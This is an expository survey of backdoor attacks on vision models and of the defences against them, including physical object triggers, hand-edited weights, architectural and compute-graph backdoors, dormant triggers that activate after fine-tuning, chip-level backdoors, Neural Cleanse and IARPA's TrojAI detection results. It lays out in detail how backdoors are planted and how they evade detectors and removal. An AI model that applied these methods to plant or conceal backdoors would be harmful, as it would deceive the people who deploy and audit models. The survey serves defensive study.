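An image generator can add an object to thousands of existing photos, so nobody has to take new ones. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) automates both the choice of object and the editing. A language model suggests common objects that would look natural in the pictures. The generator adds each candidate to some trial photos, and a model that can interpret images checks whether the object is there and fits the scene. Only objects that pass in at least half of the trials are kept. For a set of photos of 15 dog breeds, the researchers used a red flower and a harness. When they tried a food bag and aimed for a poisoning rate of 10%, the generator produced enough acceptable pictures for only 0.91%.

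The attacker labels the edited photos "Maltese dog", and the victim trains the classifier on data that includes them. With a poisoning rate of 5%, one of the networks assigned 95.7% of test photos with a generated flower to the target class, and 89.7% of those with a harness. Accuracy on unedited photos fell by less than two percentage points.

Wang, Chen and colleagues then printed test pictures and photographed the prints. The flower still worked 97.6% of the time, while the pattern from BadNets, which had worked on 99.6% of the digital pictures, never worked. The samples were small, since all the percentages for dogs are multiples of 1/42, but a difference between 41 out of 42 and none is not down to chance. Finally, they took 100 photos with each real object:

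| Poisoning rate | Success with a real red flower | Success with a real harness |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 61% |
| 10% | 79% | 70% |
| 20% | 83% | 79% |
| 30% | 89% | 83% |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the flower trigger's success rate was about 30 points lower with real flowers than with the prints. The main cause is probably that real flowers in real scenes look different from the ones the generator draws. The camera can't be the main cause, because the prints were photographed too. Wang, Chen and colleagues also found that better image editors led to higher success rates with real objects, and image editors have improved a great deal since 2023.

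They call the trigger stealthy based on a test in which 40 people tried to tell ten photos with a generated harness from ten with a real one. The participants were wrong 51.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. But they judged only whether the harness looked real, and the false labels are much easier to spot. Each breed has 1,300 training photos, and a poisoning rate of 5% amounts to 975 edited ones. About four in ten pictures in the "Maltese dog" folder would then show a dog of some other breed. Most dog owners would notice this, though someone who can't tell the breeds apart might not.

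An object also has to suit the whole data set. A collar, for example, looks natural on a dog but not on a lorry. For mixed data, Wang, Chen and colleagues either accept some odd pictures or poison only the classes where the object fits, and the backdoor then works for those classes.

### How defences coped with real objects

Researchers designed most early defences against pixel patterns. Wenger and colleagues tried four of them on the face recognisers, and Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried the same four and SentiNet on objects from public photos. For Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion, the table shows the share of backdoored models detected. For the other defences, it shows the share of pictures with the trigger detected. The figures for faces are averages over six triggers, excluding the earrings.

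| Defence | Worn objects (2020) | Objects in public photos (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 17% | 16% |
| Activation Clustering | 46% | 10% |
| Spectral Signatures | 43% | 65% |
| STRIP | 31% | 4% |
| SentiNet | – | 57% |

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for training pictures that produce unusual values inside the network, but pictures with a real object as the trigger don't produce values unusual enough to stand out. In one face recogniser, the internal values for photos with and without the trigger had correlations between 0.33 and 0.86, probably because the network already responded to things like glasses and cloth. Activation Clustering flagged 46% of the poisoned photos but also 58% to 74% of the clean ones, so it was no use for telling them apart.

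Spectral Signatures found more, but removing the suspicious photos and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points for faces and about four for public photos. If 25% of the photos are poisoned and a defender removes 43% of those, about 16% of the remaining photos are still poisoned, which was enough for the attack to work.

STRIP blends an incoming picture with various clean ones. If the model's prediction stays the same in every blend, a trigger is probably responsible. A bright square remains visible in the blends, but a tattoo or a scarf fades, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean picture. SentiNet did better on the public photos because it only identifies which region of the picture determines the prediction, and that region can contain a doormat as easily as a square. The disguised backdoors of Noppel and colleagues would still mislead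 it.

Later methods that repair the model have had more success, though with some loss of accuracy. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested five on their dog classifier. Pruning inactive units and then fine-tuning cut the flower's success rate from 96% to 18%, but clean accuracy dropped from 89% to 81%. Another method, which searches for harmful changes to pictures and trains the model to resist them, cut the harness's success rate to 1.4% and the flower's to 16%, with a similar loss of accuracy.

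Anti-Backdoor Learning, which relies on the fact that networks tend to learn poisoned pictures quickly, almost eliminated attacks using the BadNets pattern, but attacks still succeeded 65% of the time with the flower and 74% with the harness. The flower may take longer to learn because it looks different in every photo.

### Detectors, vehicles and robots

Much of the recent work concerns object detectors. An attacker can try to make a detector mislabel objects or overlook them. Wang, Chen and colleagues found the second easier. With a real lemon or beach ball in view, detectors poisoned to overlook objects missed 97% to 99% of them, while those poisoned to mislabel objects called only 70% to 80% of them aeroplanes, the target class. Making a detector overlook objects is easier because it only has to treat them as background.

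Earlier attacks on object detectors used T-shirts as triggers. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), these attacks required many real photographs, and the researchers added more from situations where the shirt worked poorly. *BadDet+* (2026) notes that attacks with synthetic triggers work poorly when transferred to physical objects such as traffic signs, and cites an attempt to improve this by training on pictures of real triggers.

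In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) show that a trigger's success can depend heavily on its size and position. They trained a detector using a patch 50 pixels wide in the top left corner as the trigger. In that position, the trigger worked 87% of the time at its original size, about 70% when enlarged to 100 pixels, and less than 10% when shrunk to 10 pixels. When they trained similar detectors with patches of 10 to 40 pixels and moved the trigger around the picture, its success rate averaged only about 4% over 144 positions.

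Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the detector on a mug seen from many angles, at many sizes and in many places, so that it learns the mug itself instead of one view of it. They report that this made the attack far more effective across positions without harming ordinary detection. The attack requires poisoning a large share of the training pictures, 30% to produce false labels and 70% to make objects disappear. They assume that the attacker controls the training completely and then publishes the model.

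Everyday objects can also trigger backdoors in models that combine images and language. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes BadVLMDriver, an attack in which physical objects such as roadside signs mislead a model that helps drive a car. *FlowHijack* (2026) attacks robot-control models with triggers that include a potted plant in the background and a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt. It uses visual triggers partly because an attacker can't easily slip words into a user's instructions without someone noticing. *FIGhost* (2025) found that most work on physical backdoors dealt with detectors and that few researchers had looked at vision-language models.

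*FIGhost* also points out a practical drawback that laboratory success rates don't measure. An object left in a scene affects everything that passes, so the attacker can't choose the moment or the victim, and someone has to go back and remove it. This is a serious problem for a sticker on a road sign, which every passing car would misread until somebody investigated, but it hardly matters for sunglasses, which the attacker can put on at the door and take off inside. Face recognition at an entrance is therefore the most plausible use of an object trigger, and its success rates with real objects are among the highest. In tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues, a bandana fooled a face verification system 91.6% of the time after they had poisoned only 1% of its training pictures.

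## Backdoors placed in weights, model structure or hardware

In most of the attacks described so far, the backdoor came from altered training pictures, and someone who had those pictures could look for it there. An attacker who can change the model directly doesn't need to alter any pictures. In the tennis-ball example, 50 photos with false labels moved the weight on the ball from 0 to 9. Anyone who can edit the model file could replace the 0 with a 9. The training data would be clean, and the model would still classify a wolf with a ball as a husky.

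### Weights edited by hand

A deep network is harder to edit, because it has no ready-made ball feature and nobody knows what most of its weights do. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) shows that editing one is still practical. Many units in a trained network barely affect its answers on ordinary pictures. The attacker picks some that respond a little differently when the trigger is present, strengthens that difference and connects it to the score for the target class. The attacker needs access to the finished model and 50 to 250 sample pictures, which don't have to come from the training set.

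Hong and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and the faces of public figures. The attack success rate was at least 96% in every case, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. The editing took a few minutes for small networks and an hour for the most complex one.

The edits also resist fine-tuning, because training changes a weight only if its feature is active. Hong and colleagues set the edited units near the end of the network to be almost inactive on clean pictures, so further training on such pictures barely changes the backdoor. After five passes of fine-tuning, the attack still worked 88% to 100% of the time. But backdoors planted by ordinary poisoning were almost as durable in the same test, working 82% to 100% of the time.

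Pruning, which removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean pictures, left attack success rates of at least 81%. On CIFAR-10, the hand-edited backdoors survived pruning less well than the poisoned ones. An attacker can get past Neural Cleanse, which searches for small triggers, by using a large one. On handwritten digits, a square 12 pixels wide cut the detection rate to 10%, though it covers 18% of the picture.

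Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, got a very different result with hand-edited weights. They fine-tuned a model for German traffic signs on Belgian ones, and the backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data. Hong and colleagues had fine-tuned on the task the model already performed. This could explain the difference, because units that are inactive on one kind of picture may be active on another.

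Hong and colleagues argue that no defence can stop every backdoor of this kind, because an attacker who knows the defence can edit the model to evade it. A separate mathematical proof from the same year, 2022, shows that some backdoors cannot be detected. Hong and colleagues compare the problem to finding malicious functions in a compiled program, which no automatic tool can do in general. They suggest that a customer could demand a cryptographic proof that the contractor trained the model as agreed, instead of searching the finished model, but they considered this too inefficient to be practical in 2022.

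### Rules in the model's structure

A user who distrusts a network's weights can discard them and retrain the same network from random weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues designed a backdoor that survives this retraining, even on clean data, because it is built into the network's structure, meaning its layers and the connections between them. Developers often copy a structure from published code, so an attacker only has to publish code that contains the backdoor.

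The altered structure has an extra connection that carries the original picture past most of the layers. Along this connection, a fixed calculation measures the amounts of white and black in each small area and multiplies them. The product is close to zero for an area that is only white or only black, and very large for a tiny checkerboard, which is the trigger. The network adds the result to the values entering its last layers. The calculation has no trainable weights, so training can't change it.

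On CIFAR-10, the backdoored network labelled 80.2% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 81.4% for an unaltered one. With the checkerboard in the corner, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then reset all the weights and trained the network to recognise 12 celebrities. The trigger again reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, and one retrained network labelled every face that had a checkerboard as "Will Smith". Resetting and retraining did remove backdoors planted by poisoning or by editing weights.

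The attacker could not have picked Will Smith in advance, because the rule only sends large numbers into the last layers, and the weights the victim later trains determine the label. The trigger must also be rare in the training data, because if the calculation reacts to ordinary pictures, the other layers can learn during training to cancel its effect.

Such a backdoor is visible in the model's code, but not in the training data or a test of clean accuracy. Bober-Irizar and colleagues recommend rejecting any structure that has a direct connection of this kind from the input to the output. But reviewers may well overlook the connection. A study cited in the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) found that only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added part. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation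 Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) hid a rule in the code of models that combine images and text. They propose a tool that audits the code and calculations that come with a model, as well as its weights.

### An extra branch in the model file

Many file formats store a model's weights together with its computational graph, the list of calculations the computer carries out. In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer described *ShadowLogic*, a way to plant a backdoor by adding a branch to this graph (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024). The attacker must be able to alter the file, but does not need to retrain the model or have any training data. Because the model is already trained, the attacker knows its labels and can choose the target class.

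In the first demonstration, the branch checks whether the picture contains an almost pure red pixel and, if so, overrides the scores. A standard ImageNet classifier labelled 11 test pictures correctly, including a Pomeranian, a plunger and a parachute. When a red square was added to the corner of each picture, it labelled all 11 "tench", a kind of fish. An ordinary photo that happened to contain a pure red pixel would presumably also be labelled "tench".

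The second demonstration has no visible trigger. Whenever the model's answer is "German shepherd", the branch changes it to "Pomeranian". This is easy to catch, because the model will misclassify every German shepherd in a test set.

The third uses YOLO, a detector common in smart cameras. If YOLO detects both a person and a cup in the scene, the branch deletes the person from its output. Because YOLO already recognises cups, the attacker doesn't have to train it to recognise the trigger at many distances and angles, as earlier attacks with everyday objects required. But people often hold cups, so this trigger would also go off by accident.

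Wickens and colleagues write that the backdoor persists through fine-tuning, but they give no measured success rates. The claim is plausible because fine-tuning normally changes the weights without changing the list of calculations. Childress and colleagues say the backdoor survived even complete retraining on ImageNet, but HiddenLayer's post describes no such experiment.

A user who opens the file in a graph viewer can see the branch, and comparing the graph with the original model's would make it obvious. Software that runs the model may not make any such check. A later paper on language models, also called *ShadowLogic* (2025), points out that the documentation for ONNX Runtime, which runs models in the format HiddenLayer used, mentions no built-in integrity checks or signatures for graphs.

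It isn't clear whether anyone has used this kind of backdoor in an attack. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner has flagged suspicious branches in files on Hugging Face, a large public collection of models, including one in a file called SoccerTwos. As of July 2025, no public analysis had shown that any of these branches could be triggered.

An attacker can add a backdoor even after the user has checked both the code and the weights. To run a model on a particular device, developers use a compiler, which translates the model into instructions for that device. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack in which a compromised compiler inserts the trigger detector during this translation, so only the compiled version contains the backdoor.

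### Backdoors that wait for the user to adapt the model

Someone who downloads a pre-trained model may test it thoroughly before adapting it to a new task. Two attacks published in 2026 evade such tests because the trigger does nothing until the user has adapted the model. The latent backdoor of 2019 worked similarly, but the attacker had to guess a class that the user would add.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks visual prompt learning, an efficient way to adapt a classifier without changing its weights. The user trains a border of coloured pixels, called a prompt, that goes around every picture and fits the model to the new task. Each new label reuses an old one, and the pairing can be arbitrary, so "goldfish" may mean "automobile". To plant the backdoor, the attacker alternates between training a border, as the user will later do, and training the model to respond to the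 trigger when a border is present.

After adaptation, the trigger, a small white square, worked about 97% to 99% of the time on three models and three tasks. Before adaptation, its success rate on ImageNet was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model. A trigger with no effect would produce this rate, because each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the test pictures.

According to the same comparison, however, a backdoored ResNet50 misclassified 24.16% of the pictures with the trigger, exactly the same share as the clean model. It misclassified about 28% without the trigger, which would mean that adding the white square made it more accurate. The clean model's results may appear twice by mistake, and the 0.10% figure needs confirmation.

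The backdoor also lowered this model's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 72.0%, which a user who knows the usual figure might notice. But after adaptation to the new task, CIFAR-10, the backdoored model was 91.0% accurate, compared with 51.6% for a clean model, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures, so a user choosing between the two would probably take the backdoored one.

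Yang and colleagues tried six defences, three that detect backdoors and three that try to remove them. They ran each detector on six backdoored models. The table gives one example for each removal method.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small trigger for each class | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates units and looks for suspicious effects | Rated all six models clean |
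| MNTD | Asks 50 classifiers trained to recognise backdoored models | At least 98% flagged the two largest models; 2% to 40% flagged the other four |
| NAD | Fine-tunes the model with a second copy as a guide | Trigger still worked 99.1% of the time; accuracy fell from 91.0% to 81.7% |
| CLP | Prunes suspicious channels | Stopped the attack; accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Tries to make the model unlearn the backdoor | Did not stop the attack; accuracy fell to 13.9% |

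Yang and colleagues count CLP as a failure because it lowered the model's accuracy. But a clean version of that model reached only 54.1% on the same task, so the model was roughly as accurate after CLP as it would have been without a backdoor.

Both the paper and Help Net Security's news report, *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, say the scanners passed the models because the backdoor was still dormant. But the paper's three detectors examined models that had already been adapted, in which the trigger worked, so scanning again after adaptation with Neural Cleanse or ABS would not have helped.

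The attack requires the user to choose prompt learning and pair the labels as the provider recommends. The attacker also has to know roughly what the task will be. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model with photos of faces and then adapted it to CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but the model's accuracy was 11.5%, too low for anyone to use it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, try to plant a backdoor without knowing the task. Their attacker simulates a few steps of fine-tuning on public ImageNet pictures and adjusts the model so that similar steps will switch the backdoor on. Another loss term keeps the model's answers close to those of a clean model until then.

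They tested this on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and fine-tuned it on five image collections, including ones of pets, flowers and food. The backdoor's success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards. It was between 94% and 100% with different ways of fine-tuning. It was 96.5% even when the user fine-tuned all the weights, which had completely disabled the latent backdoor in the experiment by Jin and colleagues.

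The trigger is a pattern too faint to see, so the attacker has to edit the image file and can't use a physical object. It is also unclear how an attacker who doesn't know the task would pick the target class. In the tests, the target was the first class in each of the user's collections. Li and colleagues argue that a model represents a common concept such as "dog" similarly across collections, which suggests the attacker should choose a target likely to occur in many tasks.

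The attack evaded all seven defences that Li and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the backdoor, which is inactive until the model is fine-tuned, so the result is not evidence that a scan of the fine-tuned model would also miss it.

### Half in the model, half in the chip

All these backdoors are in the software, where a careful enough inspector could in principle find them. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it. Phones, cars and other devices often use special-purpose chips to save power, and the company that sells the device usually has another firm design or manufacture them.

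In the model, the attacker alters at most three units so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger is present. These values alone don't stop the model from classifying the picture correctly. On the chip, one small circuit detects the high values, and a second circuit then adds a large number to the score for the target class.

On an ordinary computer, the altered models assigned at most 0.6% of pictures with the trigger to the target class. With the malicious circuits, the figure was 100% for the version that uses one unit and 93% to 100% for the version that uses three. Clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

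Neural Cleanse and MNTD detected none of the altered models. Both look for signs that a model misclassifies pictures with the trigger, which the altered models don't do on their own. Fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor either, even when the defender had pictures with the trigger and their correct labels. The model already gives those labels, so training has almost no error to correct.

Splitting the rule helps the attacker evade two newer detectors, which look for suspicious pictures instead of suspicious models. They caught between 81% and 100% of the pictures with the trigger in an earlier attack that edits weights and keeps the whole rule in the model, but did no better than guessing against HAMLOCK.

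The attacker must control the chip's design or manufacture and know the model's weights. Such an attacker can alter even a model that the customer trained on clean data, so avoiding downloaded models does not protect against this attack. Amgain and colleagues consider only specialised chips, not the general-purpose processors in desktop computers and data centres.

They also didn't test whether inspecting the chip would reveal the circuits. They argue that inspection would be impractical because the circuits add at most 0.1% to the chip's area and 3.4% to its power use, which they say is within normal manufacturing variation. Both figures are estimates from chip-design software.

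Swarup Bhunia, one of the paper's authors, suggested two countermeasures in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*: checking the manufactured chip for added circuits, however small, and monitoring the model for anomalies while it is in use. The backdoor changes the model's answers only on the chip, so an owner who kept a copy of the model could monitor the device by running some of its recent pictures through the copy on an ordinary computer and comparing the answers. This would expose the backdoor only if one of those pictures contained the trigger.

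## Searching for hidden triggers: Neural Cleanse and the TrojAI programme

A user who receives a finished model rarely has a picture with the trigger in it. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, attempts to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. The user needs the model's weights and some clean pictures with correct labels. The method relies on the fact that a backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach. Someone would have to change a large part of each picture to make a classifier without a backdoor label every wolf a husky, but a patch the size of a ball is enough if the classifier has the tennis-ball backdoor.

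### How Neural Cleanse finds a suspicious class

For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that sends all pictures there. A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel. Adding the patch to a picture x gives

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel remains, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. To test class t, the method searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

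Σ loss(f(x′), t) + λ × |m|

The first term is the cross-entropy loss over the clean pictures after they are altered, which is small when the model assigns them to t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of all the values in the mask, or roughly the number of pixels the patch covers, and λ sets how much the patch's size counts. The search changes the mask and pattern by gradient steps, adjusting λ as it goes so that the model still assigns more than 99% of the altered pictures to t.

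The result is one mask size per class. To decide whether a size is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse measures how far each size lies from the median and takes the median of those distances, called the MAD. Then

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

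Suppose a classifier for seven kinds of animal has mask sizes of 12, 70, 80, 85, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 85. The distances from it are 73, 15, 5, 0, 5, 15 and 25, and their median is 15. The class with the smallest mask has an index of 73 / (1.4826 × 15), or 3.3, so the method flags it. The class with the next smallest mask has an index of 0.7. If the attacker had used a larger trigger, so that the smallest mask was 50 pixels instead of 12, the index would be 1.6 and the model would pass.

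The index is useless for a classifier with only two labels, such as husky and wolf. The two trigger sizes are always equally far from their median, so the index is 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, however much the sizes differ.

### What it found and what it assumes

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers, which recognised handwritten digits, German traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2, and the method identified the right target class each time. In two of the face recognisers it also flagged classes that were not targets, 23 in a model that recognised 1,283 people and one in the other.

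Wang and colleagues had poisoned four of the models themselves, using a white square as the trigger. In these models, the reconstructed patch looked roughly like the square and appeared in the same place. The other two models came from an earlier attack that designs its trigger to excite particular units in the network. In those, Neural Cleanse found much smaller patches in other places, one covering about 311 pixels compared with 3,481 for the attacker's trigger. Such patches are enough to expose the backdoor, but they don't reliably show what trigger the attacker will use.

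The search took about 15 seconds per class on the model with 1,283 people, for a total of 5.2 hours. A short search of every class, followed by a full search of the most suspicious ones, reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

These results depend on several assumptions about the attacker:

- **The trigger is small.** On traffic signs, detection failed once the white square covered more than about a fifth of the picture. On the 1,283 faces it still worked at 39%, because honest classes there needed larger masks.
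- **Few classes are targets.** With more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs as targets, small masks were no longer unusual, and the index missed them.
- **The trigger works on every other class.** If it works only on wolves, the defender has to search each pair of classes separately, which for 43 classes means 1,806 searches instead of 43.
- **The trigger looks the same every time.** The method fits one mask and one pattern to all pictures, which suits a pasted square but not a scarf. This probably explains why it caught only about one in six models with real objects as triggers.

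If several triggers lead to the same class, a single search finds only one. Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers in a traffic-sign model. Three rounds of searching and repairing brought each trigger's success rate below 5%.

### The TrojAI programme

Six models are a small sample. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, describes tests on a much larger scale. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA wanted automatic tools to help a buyer who receives a trained model without its training data decide whether to trust it. In 2022 it added a second phase, which included removing backdoors.

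NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for 27 rounds of tests, and put backdoors in about half of them. The models included 6,790 image classifiers, as well as object detectors, language models, malware detectors and agents that act in simulated worlds. In most rounds the organisers published some of the models and kept the others secret. Research teams from universities and companies submitted backdoor detectors as software, which NIST ran on the secret models without an internet connection.

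For the early image rounds, the organisers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes. The trigger was either a coloured polygon or a colour filter over the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model such a condition, the organisers also trained it on correctly labelled pictures in which the trigger appeared on the wrong class. They tried to make all the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, because detectors tended to flag ordinary errors as backdoors.

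TrojAI left out backdoors in a model's structure, on the grounds that a buyer can easily compare the structure with a published design. This may be optimistic, since reviewers can easily overlook an added part.

### How TrojAI scored the detectors

A detector had to give the probability that a model contained a backdoor. In the early rounds, the main score was the cross-entropy loss, and the target was half the loss of a detector that always answers 50%. Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the teams spent much of their time making their detectors' probabilities less extreme.

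The programme later switched to the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. This is the chance that the detector gives a random backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when backdoors are rare. A detector with an AUC of 0.96 might catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. That works well if half the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI. If only one model in 1,000 has one, the detector will wrongly flag about 100 clean models for each backdoored model it examines.

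### Two ways to search

Most successful detectors either analysed the weights or searched for a trigger. Weight analysis doesn't require running the model on any pictures. One method uses only the weights of the last layer. A backdoored model has to assign almost any picture containing the trigger to the target class, so the weights leading to that class tend to have an unusually large sum. Other methods collect many statistics about the weights and use them to train a second classifier, which was a logistic model in one team's case, to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

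The units within a layer can swap places without changing what the model does, so weights in the same position in two models trained from scratch may be unrelated. In tests on models from an earlier public competition, sorting the weights by size raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. But when all the models came from the same pre-trained network, their weights already matched, and sorting threw away useful information. For one kind of network, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

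The other approach, trigger inversion, develops the idea behind Neural Cleanse. K-Arm saves 62% to 99% of the scanning time by concentrating on the classes whose patches shrink fastest. TopoTrigger steers the search towards patches that form one connected shape, since real triggers are rarely scattered pixels. For object detectors, which mark many boxes in each picture, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, against a limit of 10 minutes. ODSCAN met the limit by testing all boxes briefly and then pursuing the most promising ones.

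The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach. A dash means they give no figure.

| Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, four rounds, 2020–21 | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Text tasks, five rounds, 2021–22 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.77 (one round) |
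| Malware in PDF files, December 2022 | – | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. The evidence for image classifiers is mixed, since weight analysis did better in the 2022 round. Weight analysis did much worse on the 2023 object detectors, which had more varied training data and designs. It also needs a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, which an ordinary user doesn't have. The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 secret models, and Reese and colleagues still consider language models an unsolved problem.

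### Natural triggers and false alarms

A search for triggers can also find an apparent trigger in a clean model. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for weaknesses that models learn without an attacker, such as associating cows with grass. The husky-or-wolf classifier's reliance on snow is the same kind of weakness. A patch that exploits such a weakness can look just like a planted trigger.

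A tool called Ex-Ray tries to tell planted triggers from natural ones by checking whether a patch works through the features that normally distinguish two classes. Suppose a face recogniser tells Alex from Brian by their noses. A patch that makes it mistake Alex for Brian by drawing Brian's nose is natural. If the patch works through other features, Ex-Ray treats it as planted. This check improved the accuracy of several scanners by 2% to 41%.

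Attackers can also adapt. One of the TrojAI teams developed GRASP, which adds to existing attacks by changing how the model responds to pictures close to those with the trigger. Gradient steps then no longer lead to the trigger, and GRASP evaded trigger inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

### How well detectors coped with new models

A detector trained on hundreds of models from one round may have learned the peculiarities of that round. To check this, the organisers tested detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on models from the other rounds. Detectors that did well in December mostly failed on the February models. One team's February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December models, but another team's did not.

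A later analysis found that many detectors still worked with new network designs and new source data but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the size of the gradient steps and the number of passes through the data. The evidence is thin because so many combinations are possible. For the February 2021 round, the organisers could analyse about 300 models out of some 900 million possible configurations.

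On models that answer questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well when the backdoor was weaker, meaning that its trigger worked less often. On large language models, four detectors had perfect scores on the original test, but the worst of them was close to guessing on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

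Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a specialised team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. They also recommend combining several safeguards, including provenance checks, filters for input images and monitoring during use, because no single one is sufficient.

### Removing a backdoor

A user who finds a backdoor may still want to keep the model, especially if retraining is too expensive. They can try to disable the backdoor by pruning, which sets the output of suspicious units to zero. Wang and colleagues used the patch from Neural Cleanse to find the units that reacted to it most strongly. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the units in the second-to-last layer cut the attack success rate from 97% to almost zero and lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. In one face recogniser, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 98% to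 81%. Pruning an earlier layer worked better, lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 points in all four models poisoned with the white square.

Pruning can also give a false sense of security to a defender who has only the reconstructed patch to test with. In one of the models from the earlier attack, pruning reduced the patch's success rate to 10%, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87% of the time.

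The alternative is to train the model further. Wang and colleagues did this for one pass, usually with a tenth of the training data. They compared training on clean pictures alone with training on a mixture in which a fifth of the pictures contained the reconstructed patch but kept their correct labels.

| Model | Success rate before | After clean pictures only | After adding the patch | Accuracy before and after adding the patch |
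|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% | 98.5%, 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% | 96.5%, 92.9% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 97.5%, 97.9% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 95.7%, 97.4% |
| Earlier attack, square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% | 70.8%, 79.2% |
| Earlier attack, watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 71.4%, 78.8% |

The patch matters because training the tennis-ball model on clean photos leaves the ball's weight unchanged. A photo of a wolf with a ball, correctly labelled "wolf", produces a large error, and training on it reduces that weight. The last two models were easier to repair with clean photos, probably because the earlier attack had retuned a few particular units, and small changes to those units were enough to disable the attack.

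Clean pictures alone worked better for Truong and colleagues, who used more of them. Lee and colleagues could remove the BadNets trigger this way only with a large loss of accuracy.

TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair lowers the success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. In the image round of June 2024, simple pruning of weights scored 0.52 and left models that had no backdoor with an accuracy of only 51%. The best method that Reese and colleagues describe for that round corrects the values inside the network while it processes a picture. It scored 0.94 or 0.97 (they give both figures) and left an attack success rate of 7%, but its developers had first trained it on 288 similar models, half of them backdoored.

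Another method, Selective Amnesia, uses the forgetting that ruined Husky AI. It trains the model on clean pictures with random labels until the model loses both its normal ability and the backdoor, then restores the normal ability with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. Reese and colleagues call the method promising but conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal.

### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

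Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even better detectors will miss some backdoors if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. No efficient algorithm can tell a model with such a backdoor from one without it noticeably better than by guessing. Encryption is secure in the same limited sense, because someone with unlimited computing time could break it.

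Their first result applies to any model, if the tester can only submit pictures and see the answers. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. To activate the backdoor, the attacker changes a picture slightly so that its pixels contain a valid signature. To find such a picture without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is practically impossible. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this result requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. However, someone who can read the model's code might notice the signature check.

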